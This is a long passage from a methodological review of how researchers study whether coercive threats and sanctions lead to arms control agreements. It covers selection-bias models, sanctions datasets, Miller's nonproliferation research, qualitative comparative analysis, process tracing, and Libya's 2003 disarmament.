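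A researcher studying weapons programmes has to decide which states could have had one. A list limited to states with reactors and trained physicists will miss those that never built reactors because they feared how other states would respond. A list of every country will include many that had no interest in the weapon, and their restraint will look like a success for any threat they happened to face. Nooruddin (2002) faced the same problem with sanctions in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, and treated every country as a possible American target because American motives varied too much to justify a narrower rule. Morgan and Kobayashi used nearly 850,000 yearly observations of pairs of states in one test, then repeated it with only trading partners and with only politically relevant pairs. Their main results barely changed. Researchers could run the same check on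 weapons programmes, using narrow and broad definitions of which states were capable.

### Two-stage selection models

Once the wider list exists, a *two-stage selection model* estimates who enters the record and what happens to them afterwards. In simplified form, Nooruddin's version for sanctions has two conditions:

A government imposes sanctions if a + bZ + u > 0

The sanctions succeed if c + dX + e > 0

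Z stands for the measured influences on the decision to impose sanctions, and X for the measured influences on whether they work. Everything the researcher could not measure is in u and e, and a, b, c and d are numbers to estimate. The researcher can observe the outcome only where a government imposed sanctions, and must also estimate ρ (rho), the correlation between u and e, which lies between −1 and 1. If ρ is zero, studying only imposed sanctions does not create this bias. If ρ is negative, the unmeasured factors that lead a government to impose sanctions also make them less likely to succeed.

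Unexpected sanctions provide evidence about ρ. When a government sanctions a country that was an unlikely target under the first condition, u was probably large. If such sanctions fail more often than expected from X, ρ is negative.

Nooruddin applied this model to American sanctions since 1945. His first stage covers 3,783 yearly observations of countries that the United States could have sanctioned, and his second covers the 204 in which it did. The first stage predicts sanctions from a country's trade with the United States, its form of government, whether it lay in the Western Hemisphere, whether it was a major power or belonged to the Soviet bloc, and whether it was in a militarized dispute with the United States that year. He estimated ρ at −0.849, with a standard error of 0.127. The United States apparently tended to sanction countries that were, for unmeasured reasons, hard to coerce.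 With the correction, the estimated effect of the sanctions' cost to the target fell by about half, and sanctions against democracies appeared more likely to succeed.

Drezner has two objections. The model has no stage for threats, so it treats a country that gave in to a threat the same as one that had no dispute with Washington. And because Nooruddin counts a success only in the last year of a sanction, each year of the embargo on Cuba adds another failure. A few very long embargoes could therefore strongly influence the results.

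The method also needs a variable that affects whether a government acts but has no direct effect on whether the action works. Without one, it cannot reliably separate selection from outcome, because the estimate of ρ depends heavily on the distribution assumed for u and e, which nobody can observe. Nooruddin leaves membership of the Soviet bloc out of his second stage, which assumes that membership did not affect whether sanctions worked. That is questionable because a member could turn to Moscow for help, although he does control separately for help from a powerful friend. Morgan and Kobayashi assume that an ongoing militarized dispute affects whether a government threatens sanctions, but not whether the threat succeeds. In Nooruddin's corrected results, such disputes strongly reduce the success of imposed sanctions, which casts some doubt on that assumption.

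The estimates can also be unstable. In Morgan and Kobayashi's models, ρ is close to zero for threats but −1.000 or −0.980 for imposed sanctions. The lowest possible value is −1, and an estimate at or near it is often a sign that the data contain too little information to estimate ρ well.

For arms control, a suitable variable would be hard to find. An approaching election might make a president more likely to threaten a rival's weapons programme for reasons unrelated to the programme. But the election may also lead the rival to delay signing until it knows who will be in office. Nicholas Miller has addressed the selection problem in work on sanctions against nuclear programmes.

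### Building the strategy into the statistics

Two-stage models treat the link between the stages as a correlation between hidden factors. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *Unified Theory and Test of Deterrence*, take a more direct approach and estimate a model in which each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In a simple version, a challenger attacks if

pW + (1 − p)G > S

where p is the chance that the defender fights, W is the value of a war to the challenger, G is the value of winning without one, and S is the value of leaving things alone. The researcher estimates p from the behaviour of defenders and uses it to explain the behaviour of challengers.

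Common statistical methods such as logit and probit usually assume that each factor affects the chance of attack separately. This can mislead when one factor works in two ways. A larger defending army, for example, may make war worse for the challenger and also make the defender more willing to fight. Its effect on the challenger's decision then depends on how likely the challenger already thought resistance was. Signorino and Tarar cite earlier work showing that an ordinary logit analysis of such data produces an error similar to that from omitting a relevant variable.

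This approach is attractive for arms control because it could follow a dispute from the decision to start a programme through threats and talks to an agreement. Its results depend on whether the researcher's game describes the bargaining correctly, and research on sanctions suggests that it may not. Morgan and Kobayashi tested predictions from a widely cited bargaining game and found almost no support for them. In the game, for example, threats work better when the issue matters more to the government making them. In their main test, however, threats over security issues, which they treated as the most important, worked less well. This is a crude measure of importance, since security demands are also among the hardest to grant. Morgan and Kobayashi nevertheless conclude that the game describes the wrong process. They suspect that companies adjust to sanctions quickly, after which neither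 government has much reason to respond to the other. If so, a model could fit the record fairly well and still be wrong about why targets give in.

### Threats that leave no record

All these methods require knowing who made a threat. Historians still dispute whether Roosevelt gave the German ambassador a private ultimatum over Venezuela. Morgan and Kobayashi's data include sanctions with no recorded threat before them. They think officials probably made threats in private in many of these cases, and they exclude such cases from their tests. Records can miss many threats. Drezner counted 39 Russian threats or uses of sanctions against other countries in the 1990s, while a standard list had five.

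Suppose a dataset contains 50 threats, of which ten succeeded, a rate of 20 per cent. If governments also made 25 private threats that the dataset omits, the true rate could be as low as 13 per cent, if all of those failed, or as high as 47 per cent, if they all succeeded. Readers would learn more from a range like this than from a single figure, though the researcher would still have to guess how many private threats there were.

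A state that drops a project because it anticipates a threat leaves no dispute to record. Records also miss cases, as Drezner notes, in which a government considers sanctions but doesn't threaten them because it expects them to fail. Because the missing cases include both successes and expected failures, a fuller record would not necessarily make threats look more effective. Comparing a target's behaviour before and after a rival becomes better able to strike would capture some of these cases, because the comparison doesn't require a record of threats.

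Covert sabotage also contaminates the comparison group. If a state's rivals secretly damage its programme, researchers will record the state as uncoerced. If it responds by hiding its facilities and refusing inspectors, its refusal will be counted as one that occurred without coercion, which makes threats look less harmful than they are. If the damage instead persuades it to negotiate, researchers will wrongly attribute the talks to patient diplomacy. Archives opened decades later would correct some of these errors, but the operations that governments choose to reveal may not be typical.

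## Statistical studies of threats, sanctions and nuclear restraint

Several research teams have estimated how often threats or sanctions succeed, but they studied different kinds of dispute and defined success differently. In one collection, military threats succeeded about 41 per cent of the time. In another, sanctions succeeded between 27 and 56 per cent of the time, depending on how one counts. Sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes that were already running stopped about 14 per cent of them. None of these figures measures how often threats or sanctions lead to arms control agreements.

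### What the datasets include

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 episodes in which one or more states explicitly demanded that another make a material change and threatened military force if it refused. The list excludes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to enter North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed the border and complying would have required no material change. It also excludes threats between countries already at war. Sechser counts a threat as successful if the target complied in full, which happened in 87 episodes.

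More than half of the episodes involved territory. Ninety-nine included a demand for a change of policy, and some of these also involved territory. The policy category groups the acceptance of weapons inspectors with import tariffs and the treatment of ethnic groups. Anyone using the list to study arms control would have to pick out the relevant episodes by hand and would end up with far fewer than 210.

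Many researchers now study sanctions using the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES). *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a version with 1,412 cases, each with a single target. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Nearly half of the cases are purely trade disputes. Cases in TIES last about 2.4 years on average, compared with 6.4 years in the older list by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. Morgan and colleagues think the averages differ because TIES includes bare threats, economic disputes and cases that attracted little attention.

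American law threatens sanctions against countries that take certain steps towards a bomb, so in a sense the United States is threatening every country in the world. Morgan and colleagues include a country in their data only when it breaks the law, since otherwise almost every country would appear to have complied. This rule makes sense in a study of explicit threats, but it matters a great deal for nuclear weapons because the data omit any government that dropped the idea of a bomb for fear of those sanctions.

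### What counts as a success

Morgan and colleagues calculated the success rate of sanctions, including threats of them, in several ways.

| Definition of success | Per cent of all 1,412 cases | Per cent of the 1,024 cases with a known final outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gave in, partly or fully | 27.2 | 37.5 |
| The sender got more of what it wanted than the target did | 32.2 | 44 |
| The target gave in, or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 40.8 | 56 |

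The first column counts ongoing disputes and those with unknown outcomes as failures, which alone lowers the success rate by 10 to 15 percentage points. Most of the remaining variation comes from how 192 negotiated settlements are classified. These are the most interesting cases for arms control, because a negotiated limit usually requires concessions from both sides. Under the strictest definition, a threat that led to a balanced and durable arms control treaty could count as a failure. Under the loosest, a settlement counts as a success even if the sender dropped most of its demands.

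Another difficulty is that Sechser's definition requires whoever codes a case to decide whether the threat caused the outcome before any statistical analysis begins. In 1979 Iran rejected American demands to release the hostages it had taken at the embassy in Tehran, and in 1981 it released them. Sechser does not count this as a success because the threat of force had faded by then, and he is probably right. But arms control agreements often come years after the threats that may or may not have produced them, so coding those cases this way would settle much of the research question in advance.

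### Why powerful states' threats fail more often

In Sechser's data, threats by more heavily armed states succeeded less often. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in 6 of their 33 threats against states without nuclear weapons (18 per cent), while 81 of the other 177 threats succeeded (46 per cent). Threats succeeded 36 per cent of the time when the challenger spent more on its armed forces than the target, and 60 per cent of the time when it did not.

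Sechser suspects that a challenger's power gives the target another reason to resist, because more of the target's reputation is at stake. This is close to Pauly's point about assurance, since a state that gives in to a much stronger rival can do little to stop further demands. Selection could produce the same figures if weak states tend to give a nuclear power what it wants before it makes an explicit threat. Powerful states may also make larger demands. In one of the six successes, the United States demanded the removal of the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961.

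These figures also provide very little evidence about nuclear threats as such, because only one of the six successful episodes, the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis, plausibly invoked the use of nuclear weapons. Sechser notes that a more sophisticated analysis by Beardsley and Asal found that states with nuclear superiority tend to win crises more often. He leaves the conflict between these findings for further research, some of which he has done with Matthew Fuhrmann.

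Half of the 162 threats accompanied by a show of force (troop mobilisations or conspicuous manoeuvres) succeeded, compared with 6 of the 48 threats without one. Governments probably mobilise when they care most about the issue and are readiest to fight, and a target may respond to that readiness with or without a show of force. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a government should mobilise its army.

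### Results that depend on the choice of variables

The comparisons above take one factor at a time. Most studies of sanctions use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, but the estimate can change when a researcher adds or drops a variable. To test for this, Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, took 18 factors that earlier scholars had linked to success and ran a regression on every possible combination, 262,143 models in all. They then checked whether each factor's estimated effect kept the same sign and remained statistically significant. They used an earlier version of TIES, covering 888 cases from 1971 to 2000, and counted negotiated settlements as successes.

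Sanctions worked better when they would cost the target a lot and when an international institution was involved. These two factors passed the test for threats, for imposed sanctions and for both together. Other well-known explanations did badly. The sender's own costs appeared to help or hurt depending on which other variables were in the model, and an alliance between sender and target had no systematic effect.

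Pairing a threat with an inducement was associated with greater success in nearly every model, though the estimate was statistically significant in only about half of them. The association disappeared for imposed sanctions. Bapat and colleagues suggest that targets open to an offer had already accepted it before sanctions began, leaving those that were harder to persuade.

The evidence for this finding is very thin, however. In the data that Bapat and colleagues used, coders had recorded an inducement in only 19 cases. They had marked 613 others as having none and 256 as missing, and Bapat and colleagues filled in the missing values statistically. Morgan and colleagues have since stopped recording "none", reasoning that failing to find an inducement does not prove that nobody offered one.

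The results for weapons disputes are hard to interpret. Bapat and colleagues grouped weapons proliferation with territorial disputes, human rights and attempts to destabilise governments as high-salience issues. High salience was associated with more success in their analysis of threats alone, but with less success in their analysis of threats and imposed sanctions together. Morgan and Kobayashi, as described earlier, found that threats over security issues worked less well. The results for Bapat and colleagues' broad category do not support a conclusion about nuclear programmes, let alone other weapons.

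Trying every combination of the 18 factors prevents a researcher from picking a convenient one, but it cannot correct for a confounder missing from all of them. None of the factors measures how badly the target wants to keep the disputed policy.

Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, tested three explanations for why threats of sanctions work. The target may fear the economic cost, have good information about how determined the sender is, or believe the threat because the sender's leaders would suffer politically at home for backing down. They measured these, respectively, with news reports of the expected cost, the number of steps between the two states in the worldwide network of alliances, and how democratic the sender was.

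Only the expected cost predicted whether a threat succeeded. Each step up a three-point cost scale (minor, major, severe) multiplied the odds of success by about 5.9. If 30 per cent of threats with minor expected costs succeeded, about 72 per cent of those with major expected costs would. Neither democracy nor closeness in the alliance network predicted by itself whether a threat succeeded, although both made threats more effective relative to imposed sanctions.

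The estimate of 5.9 may be too high because, for this test, Walentek and colleagues looked only at disputes that ended before anyone imposed sanctions. That leaves out many failed threats, as Drezner's count also did. Their result fits Bapat and colleagues' finding that cost matters, but it is weak evidence of how much it matters.

### Dependence on the United States and the decision to start a programme

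*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) studies restraint by governments that never broke the law, an effect that TIES leaves out by design. Miller argues that sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way, but have deterred states from starting one. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, and the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. Governments that depended heavily on the United States then had a great deal to lose by starting a programme. The governments that still started one were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, which is why the sanctions imposed on them usually failed.

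To test this, Miller used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000 and a list he compiled of American nonproliferation sanctions. He measured each country's economic and security dependence on the United States. In his later book, this measure consists of trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. He examined whether dependence was related to a country's decision to pursue nuclear weapons, and whether the relationship changed once the laws were in place. He found that after the late 1970s the states most vulnerable to American sanctions were deterred from starting programmes. *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile from the time he finished his doctorate, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple had done so since.

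The comparison over time is the best part of the design. Countries that host American troops may not want a bomb because the United States already protects them, and in a simple comparison of dependent and independent countries, that restraint would look like an effect of sanctions. But the United States protected many of these countries before the 1970s too, so if protection were the whole explanation, dependence should have mattered about as much before the laws as after them. The comparison also helps address the possibility that the countries keenest on nuclear weapons had all started by 1976, leaving few candidates. That would lower the number of new programmes everywhere, whereas Miller expects a drop among countries that relied on the United States.

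*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses *Stopping the Bomb*, the 2018 book in which Miller developed the argument. According to Fuhrmann's review, the book finds that sanctions against active nuclear programmes succeeded in 3 of 22 cases. Miller expects imposed sanctions to work only if they surprise the target. This can happen when a government started its programme before the sanctions laws existed, as South Korea and Taiwan did, or when it prepared for American sanctions but faced much broader ones, as Iraq did.

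The finding fits the distinction between deterrence and compellence. A standing threat deterred governments from starting a nuclear programme, but it seldom persuaded governments that already had one to close it.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The late 1970s are a difficult cutoff for this argument because other things changed at about the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, entered into force in 1970. Fuhrmann suggests that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may partly reflect the treaty's effect. Comparing the years before and after 1970 would be the natural check, but the periods after 1970 and after 1976 overlap so much that it might not be possible to separate them statistically.

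Miller replies that the treaty did little by itself in its first six years. Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976, and many of the countries that worried Washington most had not ratified. When he includes treaty membership and dependence in one model, each reduces the odds that a country pursues nuclear weapons. This is a good answer to the claim that the treaty explains everything, but it is less convincing about the treaty's later influence, which may have grown as more countries joined. Miller accepts that the effects of the treaty and dependence are hard to separate. He adds that the United States would deserve some of the credit anyway, since it helped create the treaty and pressed others to ratify.

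Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, points to what is now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members began to restrict nuclear exports in the mid-1970s. Miller's argument is stronger here. The group included the Soviet Union, Japan and the main European exporters, so its restrictions should have held back countries of every alignment. But no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme since the late 1970s, while several others have.

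Macdonald's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Miller mostly infers what governments believed from what they did, though a government can believe a threat and still defy it. She suggests that Taiwan may have continued its nuclear work because it feared that the United States would abandon it whether or not it complied, or because it thought it could keep the work secret. Miller agrees that more evidence from inside the targeted governments would have improved the book, and attributes the gap to a shortage of declassified documents and the limits of his language skills. Without such evidence, the statistics can show that dependent states held back when the theory says they should have, but not that their leaders were considering sanctions.

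The historian Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was credible. The United States waived sanctions on Pakistan and India, and the American economy was in trouble in the 1970s, so Washington needed the cooperation of the allies it was supposed to be threatening. In her view, the laws mainly pacified critics in Congress. Miller concedes that enforcement was uneven but points out that the United States still derailed the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in those years. His argument can survive uneven enforcement, because a threat can deter a government that only thinks punishment is likely. But uneven enforcement makes a single date for when the threat became credible a rough measure. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, for example, Pakistan could see that Washington needed its help.

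Coe disputes what he reads as a claim by Miller that inducements work less well than sanctions. He expects either to work when it is credible and large enough, because sanctions make a programme less attractive and inducements make giving it up more attractive. He argues that France and Pakistan turned down American offers because they expected to receive the benefits anyway. Miller denies making that claim. He says that inducements mattered in Iran and that a more valuable offer, such as a stronger alliance, might have worked in Pakistan.

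This exchange exposes a problem with the measure of dependence. The aid and troops that a country would lose under sanctions are also what it receives while it complies, so a high score may reflect a threat, a reward or both. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American policy to the country's material power and to a domestic consensus that let policymakers use all their tools together and made American commitments credible. If the tools always came together, a regression cannot estimate how well the threats would have worked alone. Nearly all of this evidence also concerns patrons and their clients, and a state has no aid or troops to withdraw from a rival.

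### Abandoning a programme and negotiating a limit

Miller measures whether a country pursues nuclear weapons, which is different from whether it agrees to limit them. A client state that quietly closes a laboratory after a warning from Washington has not negotiated anything with a rival, and may not have accepted new inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several agreements that limited their missiles, but neither gave up its nuclear weapons. A researcher who defined success as abandonment would count the client's decision but miss the US-Soviet agreements.

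Researchers who count only the programmes that ended can also miss a threat's side effects. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, considers inadvertent risks as well as the chance of success. Suppose one state bombs another's reactor and the target restarts its programme in a tunnel. A researcher who checks only whether the reactor closed will record a success, even though inspectors now have a much harder job. Researchers studying attacks and sabotage therefore need to follow the target for years afterwards and record what it let inspectors see.

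The negotiated settlements in TIES are closer to what is needed. The data also identify disputes in which the sender wanted to end the spread of weapons, so a researcher could count how often those ended in a settlement. But TIES records how a sanctions dispute ended, not whether inspectors arrived or whether the target did what it had agreed to do. It therefore covers at most one of the four stages of agreement, the signing of terms. Sechser's list records whether a target complied with a demand, which can happen without an agreement. Bas and Coe's history of nuclear deals is about agreements, but it is an exception among the statistical work described here.

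Miller's models include the NPT, a negotiated limit, as an influence on whether countries pursue nuclear weapons. That association is hard to interpret because governments choose whether to ratify, and those that never wanted a bomb have the least reason to refuse. Some of the treaty's apparent effect may therefore reflect intentions they already had. To test whether threats produce agreements, a researcher would have to treat joining and complying with the treaty as the outcome instead. Each year, the researcher would record the pressure and offers that each country still outside the treaty faced, and see which countries ratified, admitted inspectors and kept to the terms.

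The treaty's history also suggests that an agreement can come before the threats. According to Miller, the main obstacle to a deal with the Soviet Union was an American plan for a NATO nuclear force, which the United States dropped after China tested a bomb in 1964. Coe argues that the superpowers had a common interest in keeping other countries from arming, and that neither would have restrained its allies while the other armed its own. The sanctions laws came several years after the treaty. Fuhrmann thinks the treaty may have made sanctions easier to justify, because it spelled out what states had promised not to do. If so, credible threats and negotiated limits are connected partly because the limits led to the threats, and a study that recorded only whether a country faced both would get the direction of cause and effect wrong.

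### How much a small sample can show

Even with the right outcome, there may be too few cases. Suppose a researcher finds 30 comparable disputes over weapons programmes, 15 with a threat and 15 without, and that agreements follow in 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other. The usual approximation for the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

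where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of cases. With 0.5, 0.3 and 15 cases in each group, the margin is about 34 percentage points. The observed difference of 20 points is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 54. Threats might be somewhat harmful or enormously helpful, and the researcher could not tell which.

The study would need about 90 disputes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points. Small studies also tend to overestimate effects. With 30 cases, a difference has to be about 34 points to reach statistical significance, so if the true effect is 20 points, any significant result will overstate it by at least 70 per cent. Journals that prefer significant results would therefore publish mostly overestimates.

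By this standard, the poor record of nuclear-armed challengers in Sechser's data is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the gap is 28 points and the margin about 15. The record of sanctions against nuclear programmes already under way is much less certain. Sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases, or 14 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 35 per cent, and reclassifying one failure as a success would raise the rate to 18 per cent.

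These calculations assume that the cases are independent, and many are not. Between 2000 and 2005 the United States threatened one country after another with sanctions unless it agreed to exempt Americans from prosecution by the International Criminal Court. Morgan and colleagues count 71 such cases, which make up 38 per cent of all the non-trade disputes in those years. Much of what happened in one of them probably happened in the others for the same reasons. A standard formula for the number of independent cases that a cluster is worth is

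n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

where n is the number of cases and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If r were 0.5, the 71 cases would contain about as much information as two unrelated ones.

Miller's sample has the same problem, although it looks much larger than 30. A hundred countries observed for 51 years provide 5,100 yearly observations, but a nuclear programme starts in very few of them. The information about when governments start programmes comes mainly from the dozen or so that did. Historians can disagree about when a programme began because governments rarely announce it. Only a couple of the starts fall after the laws took effect, so moving one of the four that Miller dates to 1970–1976 a few years later would noticeably increase that number.

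## Comparative case studies and process tracing

Because disputes over weapons programmes are few and varied, many scholars study a handful of them in depth. A case study can include details that a dataset leaves out, such as what a leader said in private or whether talks had begun before the threat. But two historians can draw opposite conclusions from the same case, often because they asked different questions about it.

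### Asking every case the same questions

Alexander George, a political scientist who wrote widely on coercive diplomacy, proposed a remedy called *structured, focused comparison*. He and Andrew Bennett explain it in their 2005 textbook, *Case Studies and Theory Development in the Social Sciences*. The comparison is structured because the researcher writes a list of general questions and puts all of them to every case. It is focused because the researcher covers only the parts of each history that bear on those questions. A study of threats and arms agreements could use these eight:

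1. What did the threatening government demand, what harm did it threaten, and when did the target learn of it?
2. How far had the programme got before the threat, and had the target already shown interest in a deal?
3. What did the target's leaders expect to happen if they refused, and what did they expect if they complied?
4. What was the target offered beyond relief from the threatened harm?
5. What checks would the limits have needed, and could those checks have helped someone attack the target?
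6. What else changed between the threat and the outcome, such as leaders, the economy or wars elsewhere?
7. Which stages of agreement did the two sides reach, and on what dates?
8. Who supplied the evidence, and what did they gain from telling the story that way?

The third question is the hardest to answer because it is about the target's beliefs, and researchers may be tempted to infer these from the outcome. They may assume that a target that gave in must have believed the threat. Huth and Russett criticized this kind of coding in the deterrence debate. A partial safeguard is to have one person answer the first six questions from documents written before the outcome and another person record the outcome.

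### Choosing the cases

Many case studies start from a famous agreement and look for its causes. This can make threats look more essential than they are, because it leaves out disputes that ended without agreement. Suppose a researcher collects ten agreements and finds that threats came before eight of them. If those agreements came out of 100 disputes, 80 of which involved threats, the agreement rate was 10 per cent both with and without threats. If 90 of the disputes involved threats, the rate was about 9 per cent with threats and 20 per cent without, which would suggest that threats do harm.

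A study therefore needs cases of all four kinds in this table.

| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat against the programme | Libya, 2003 | The United States and Pakistan |
| No threat against the programme | Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | The United States and China, on nuclear arsenals |

Real cases fit such categories imperfectly. Argentina and Brazil, for example, agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites without either threatening the other, but the United States was pressuring both over nuclear exports.

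The failed cases should be ones in which an agreement was possible, meaning that someone had proposed terms both sides had reason to consider. The American ultimatum to Iraq in March 2003 does not qualify. It demanded that Saddam Hussein leave the country, and Pauly reports that President George W. Bush said privately that American forces would invade even if Saddam left. Counting this as a failed threat would make threats look less effective than they are, since Washington was no longer seeking an agreement.

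### Comparing combinations of conditions

*Qualitative comparative analysis* (QCA) suits samples that are too large to describe case by case but too small for most regressions. The researcher scores every case from 0 to 1 on a few conditions, sorts the cases by their combination of scores, and looks for combinations that nearly always have the same outcome. The results can show that a condition helps in one setting and hurts in another.

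Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, applied QCA to 22 agreements since the First World War. He scored them on whether they involved rival great powers, capped national forces, demilitarised a particular area, or delegated work to an outside body. He judged success mainly by how long the agreement lasted and whether the parties went to war, and counted 13 successes, four failures and five in between.

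Agreements that demilitarised a particular place often lasted, even between great powers and with little outside supervision. The Åland Islands convention of 1921 is still in force. Caps on national forces between rival great powers did badly when there was no outside body and no demilitarised area. These cases are the London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval treaty of 1935, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. This pattern is discouraging for AI, since a cap on training would resemble a cap on national forces more than the demilitarisation of an island. But the missile treaty fits the pattern poorly, because Lippert scores its success at 0.6, closer to success than to failure.

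Three other agreements, over Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine, had identical scores on all four conditions. The first two count as successes and the third collapsed, so something outside the four conditions must have mattered.

The study covers 22 agreements, all of them signed, so it offers evidence on whether limits last but cannot show what brings rivals to sign. It also does not include threats among its four conditions, and adding them would be difficult. Four conditions allow 16 combinations, and the 22 cases fill nine of them. A fifth condition would raise the number of combinations to 32 with the same 22 cases.

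*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) includes a study, written with Jordan Becker, of when the stronger side in an arms control agreement accepts a loss of relative military power. It did so in only seven of 29 agreements. According to the study's theory, the stronger side accepts a loss when it is short of resources and also either feels secure about the wider world or sees the present balance as dangerous. The theory predicted 23 of the 29 outcomes correctly, only one more than guessing "no loss" every time. The study does show how seldom strong states give up an advantage by agreement. It also suggests, but doesn't test, that weaker states may accept an unequal deal because they fear attack.

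Bonin's *Balance of Threat, Balance of Mind* (2016) is better designed to explain why rivals sign agreements, because it covers both arms control and its absence among nuclear-armed rivals since 1949. The conditions he examines are the balance of forces, the intensity of military hostility, and how similarly the rivals think about nuclear weapons. He contrasts the United States and Russia, which kept negotiating through several crises, with the United States and China, which have had very little official discussion about restraining their arsenals. Of his conditions, military hostility is the closest to a coercive threat, but two states can be hostile without making demands of each other.

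### Testing an explanation inside one case

*Process tracing* tests a causal claim within a single case by looking for the traces that each rival explanation would leave. In a 1997 guide to research methods, Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by whether the explanation being tested requires it and whether a rival explanation could also have produced it. This gives four tests. Suppose the claim is that a threat caused a government to open talks.

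A *hoop test* checks a condition that must hold if the claim is true. For example, if a threat led leaders to negotiate, they must have known of it before they agreed to talk. The claim is rejected if they did not know, and remains possible but unproven if they did.

In a *smoking-gun test*, the researcher looks for evidence that would be hard to explain unless the threat led to talks, such as a minute in which the leader orders talks because of it. Such evidence would almost prove the threat's effect, but failing to find it means little, since few governments write such things down and fewer release them.

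A *doubly decisive test* confirms one explanation and rules out the others, but historians rarely have the evidence for one, which might have to be a complete recording of the meeting at which the leaders decided. Most evidence is only a *straw in the wind*, which makes an explanation slightly more or less likely without confirming it or ruling it out. An example is evidence that talks opened within a year of the threat.

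The tests can also take a mathematical form. The *likelihood ratio* is how probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation divided by how probable it is under the other. Bayes' theorem then says

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

If a reader starts out thinking two explanations are equally likely, evidence that is three times as likely under one as under the other raises the probability of the favoured explanation to 75 per cent (odds of 3 to 1). A sceptic who started at 20 per cent would reach about 43 per cent. A second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength would take the first reader to 90 per cent, but a second witness who only repeats the first should not change anyone's estimate.

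The table uses invented probabilities and even starting odds to show how the four tests differ.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief in the claim if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

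The political scientist Sherry Zaks objects to using such numbers for history. Nobody can measure how likely a particular cabinet minute would have been if the threat had played no part, so a researcher turns a hunch into a percentage, which readers may mistake for a measurement. She also objects that the method treats explanations as rivals when several causes may have worked together.

Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, who have done much to develop the Bayesian approach, reply that historians already make these judgements whenever they call a document telling or a coincidence suspicious. Writing the judgements down lets critics see which one they dispute. Researchers can reword the explanations so that they exclude each other, for example by treating "both causes were needed" as a separate hypothesis. They can also compare likelihoods in words rather than numbers.

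Zaks is right that the final percentage should not be trusted much. The exercise is still useful for testing whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the inputs, and Libya is a good case to try it on.

### Libya's decision of 2003

Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and soon began seeking a nuclear weapon. On 19 December 2003, eight months into the US occupation of Iraq, his government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and open them to inspection.

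During their 2004 election campaign, Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, credited the Iraq war with Libya's decision to disarm. Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced the decision days after American soldiers captured Saddam. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (winter 2005–06), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock disagreed. They argued that American force and unilateral sanctions had failed in the 1980s, and that success came after 1999, when the United States and Britain sought to change Libya's policy instead of its regime, matched Libya's concessions with their own, and kept a credible threat in reserve. They also argued that economic troubles made Libya receptive. They accept that force played some part in the result, but deny that the Iraq war explains it.

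Cheney's version is the easiest to test. If Saddam's capture on 13 December caused the decision, Libya should not have begun to disclose its programme beforehand. The claim fails this hoop test because British and American experts had already made two visits to Libyan weapons sites, the first in October and the second ending on 12 December. Pauly adds that the capture made Qaddafi hesitate, and that he went ahead only after another telephone call.

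The claim about the invasion itself is stronger, and it can be true alongside much of what Jentleson and Whytock say. Comparing the two therefore requires restating them as competing hypotheses. One is that Libya would have kept its programme past 2003 without the invasion, and the other is that it would have given it up at about the same time anyway.

Libya's earlier conduct offers some support to the second hypothesis, because Qaddafi was willing to bargain well before the invasion of Iraq. Libyan officials reportedly tried to trade away the nuclear programme, but met little enthusiasm, before the United Nations imposed sanctions in 1992 over the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In August 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects, though American sanctions would stay in place until Libya dealt with its weapons.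 Libya did so in April 1999, handing over both suspects, and secret talks with the two countries began the next month.

But in late 2001 or early 2002, while talks were under way, Libya paid the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Pauly treats this purchase as evidence against the power of threats, because American threats had become more believable after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It counts just as much against the view that sanctions and talks were already leading Libya to disarm.

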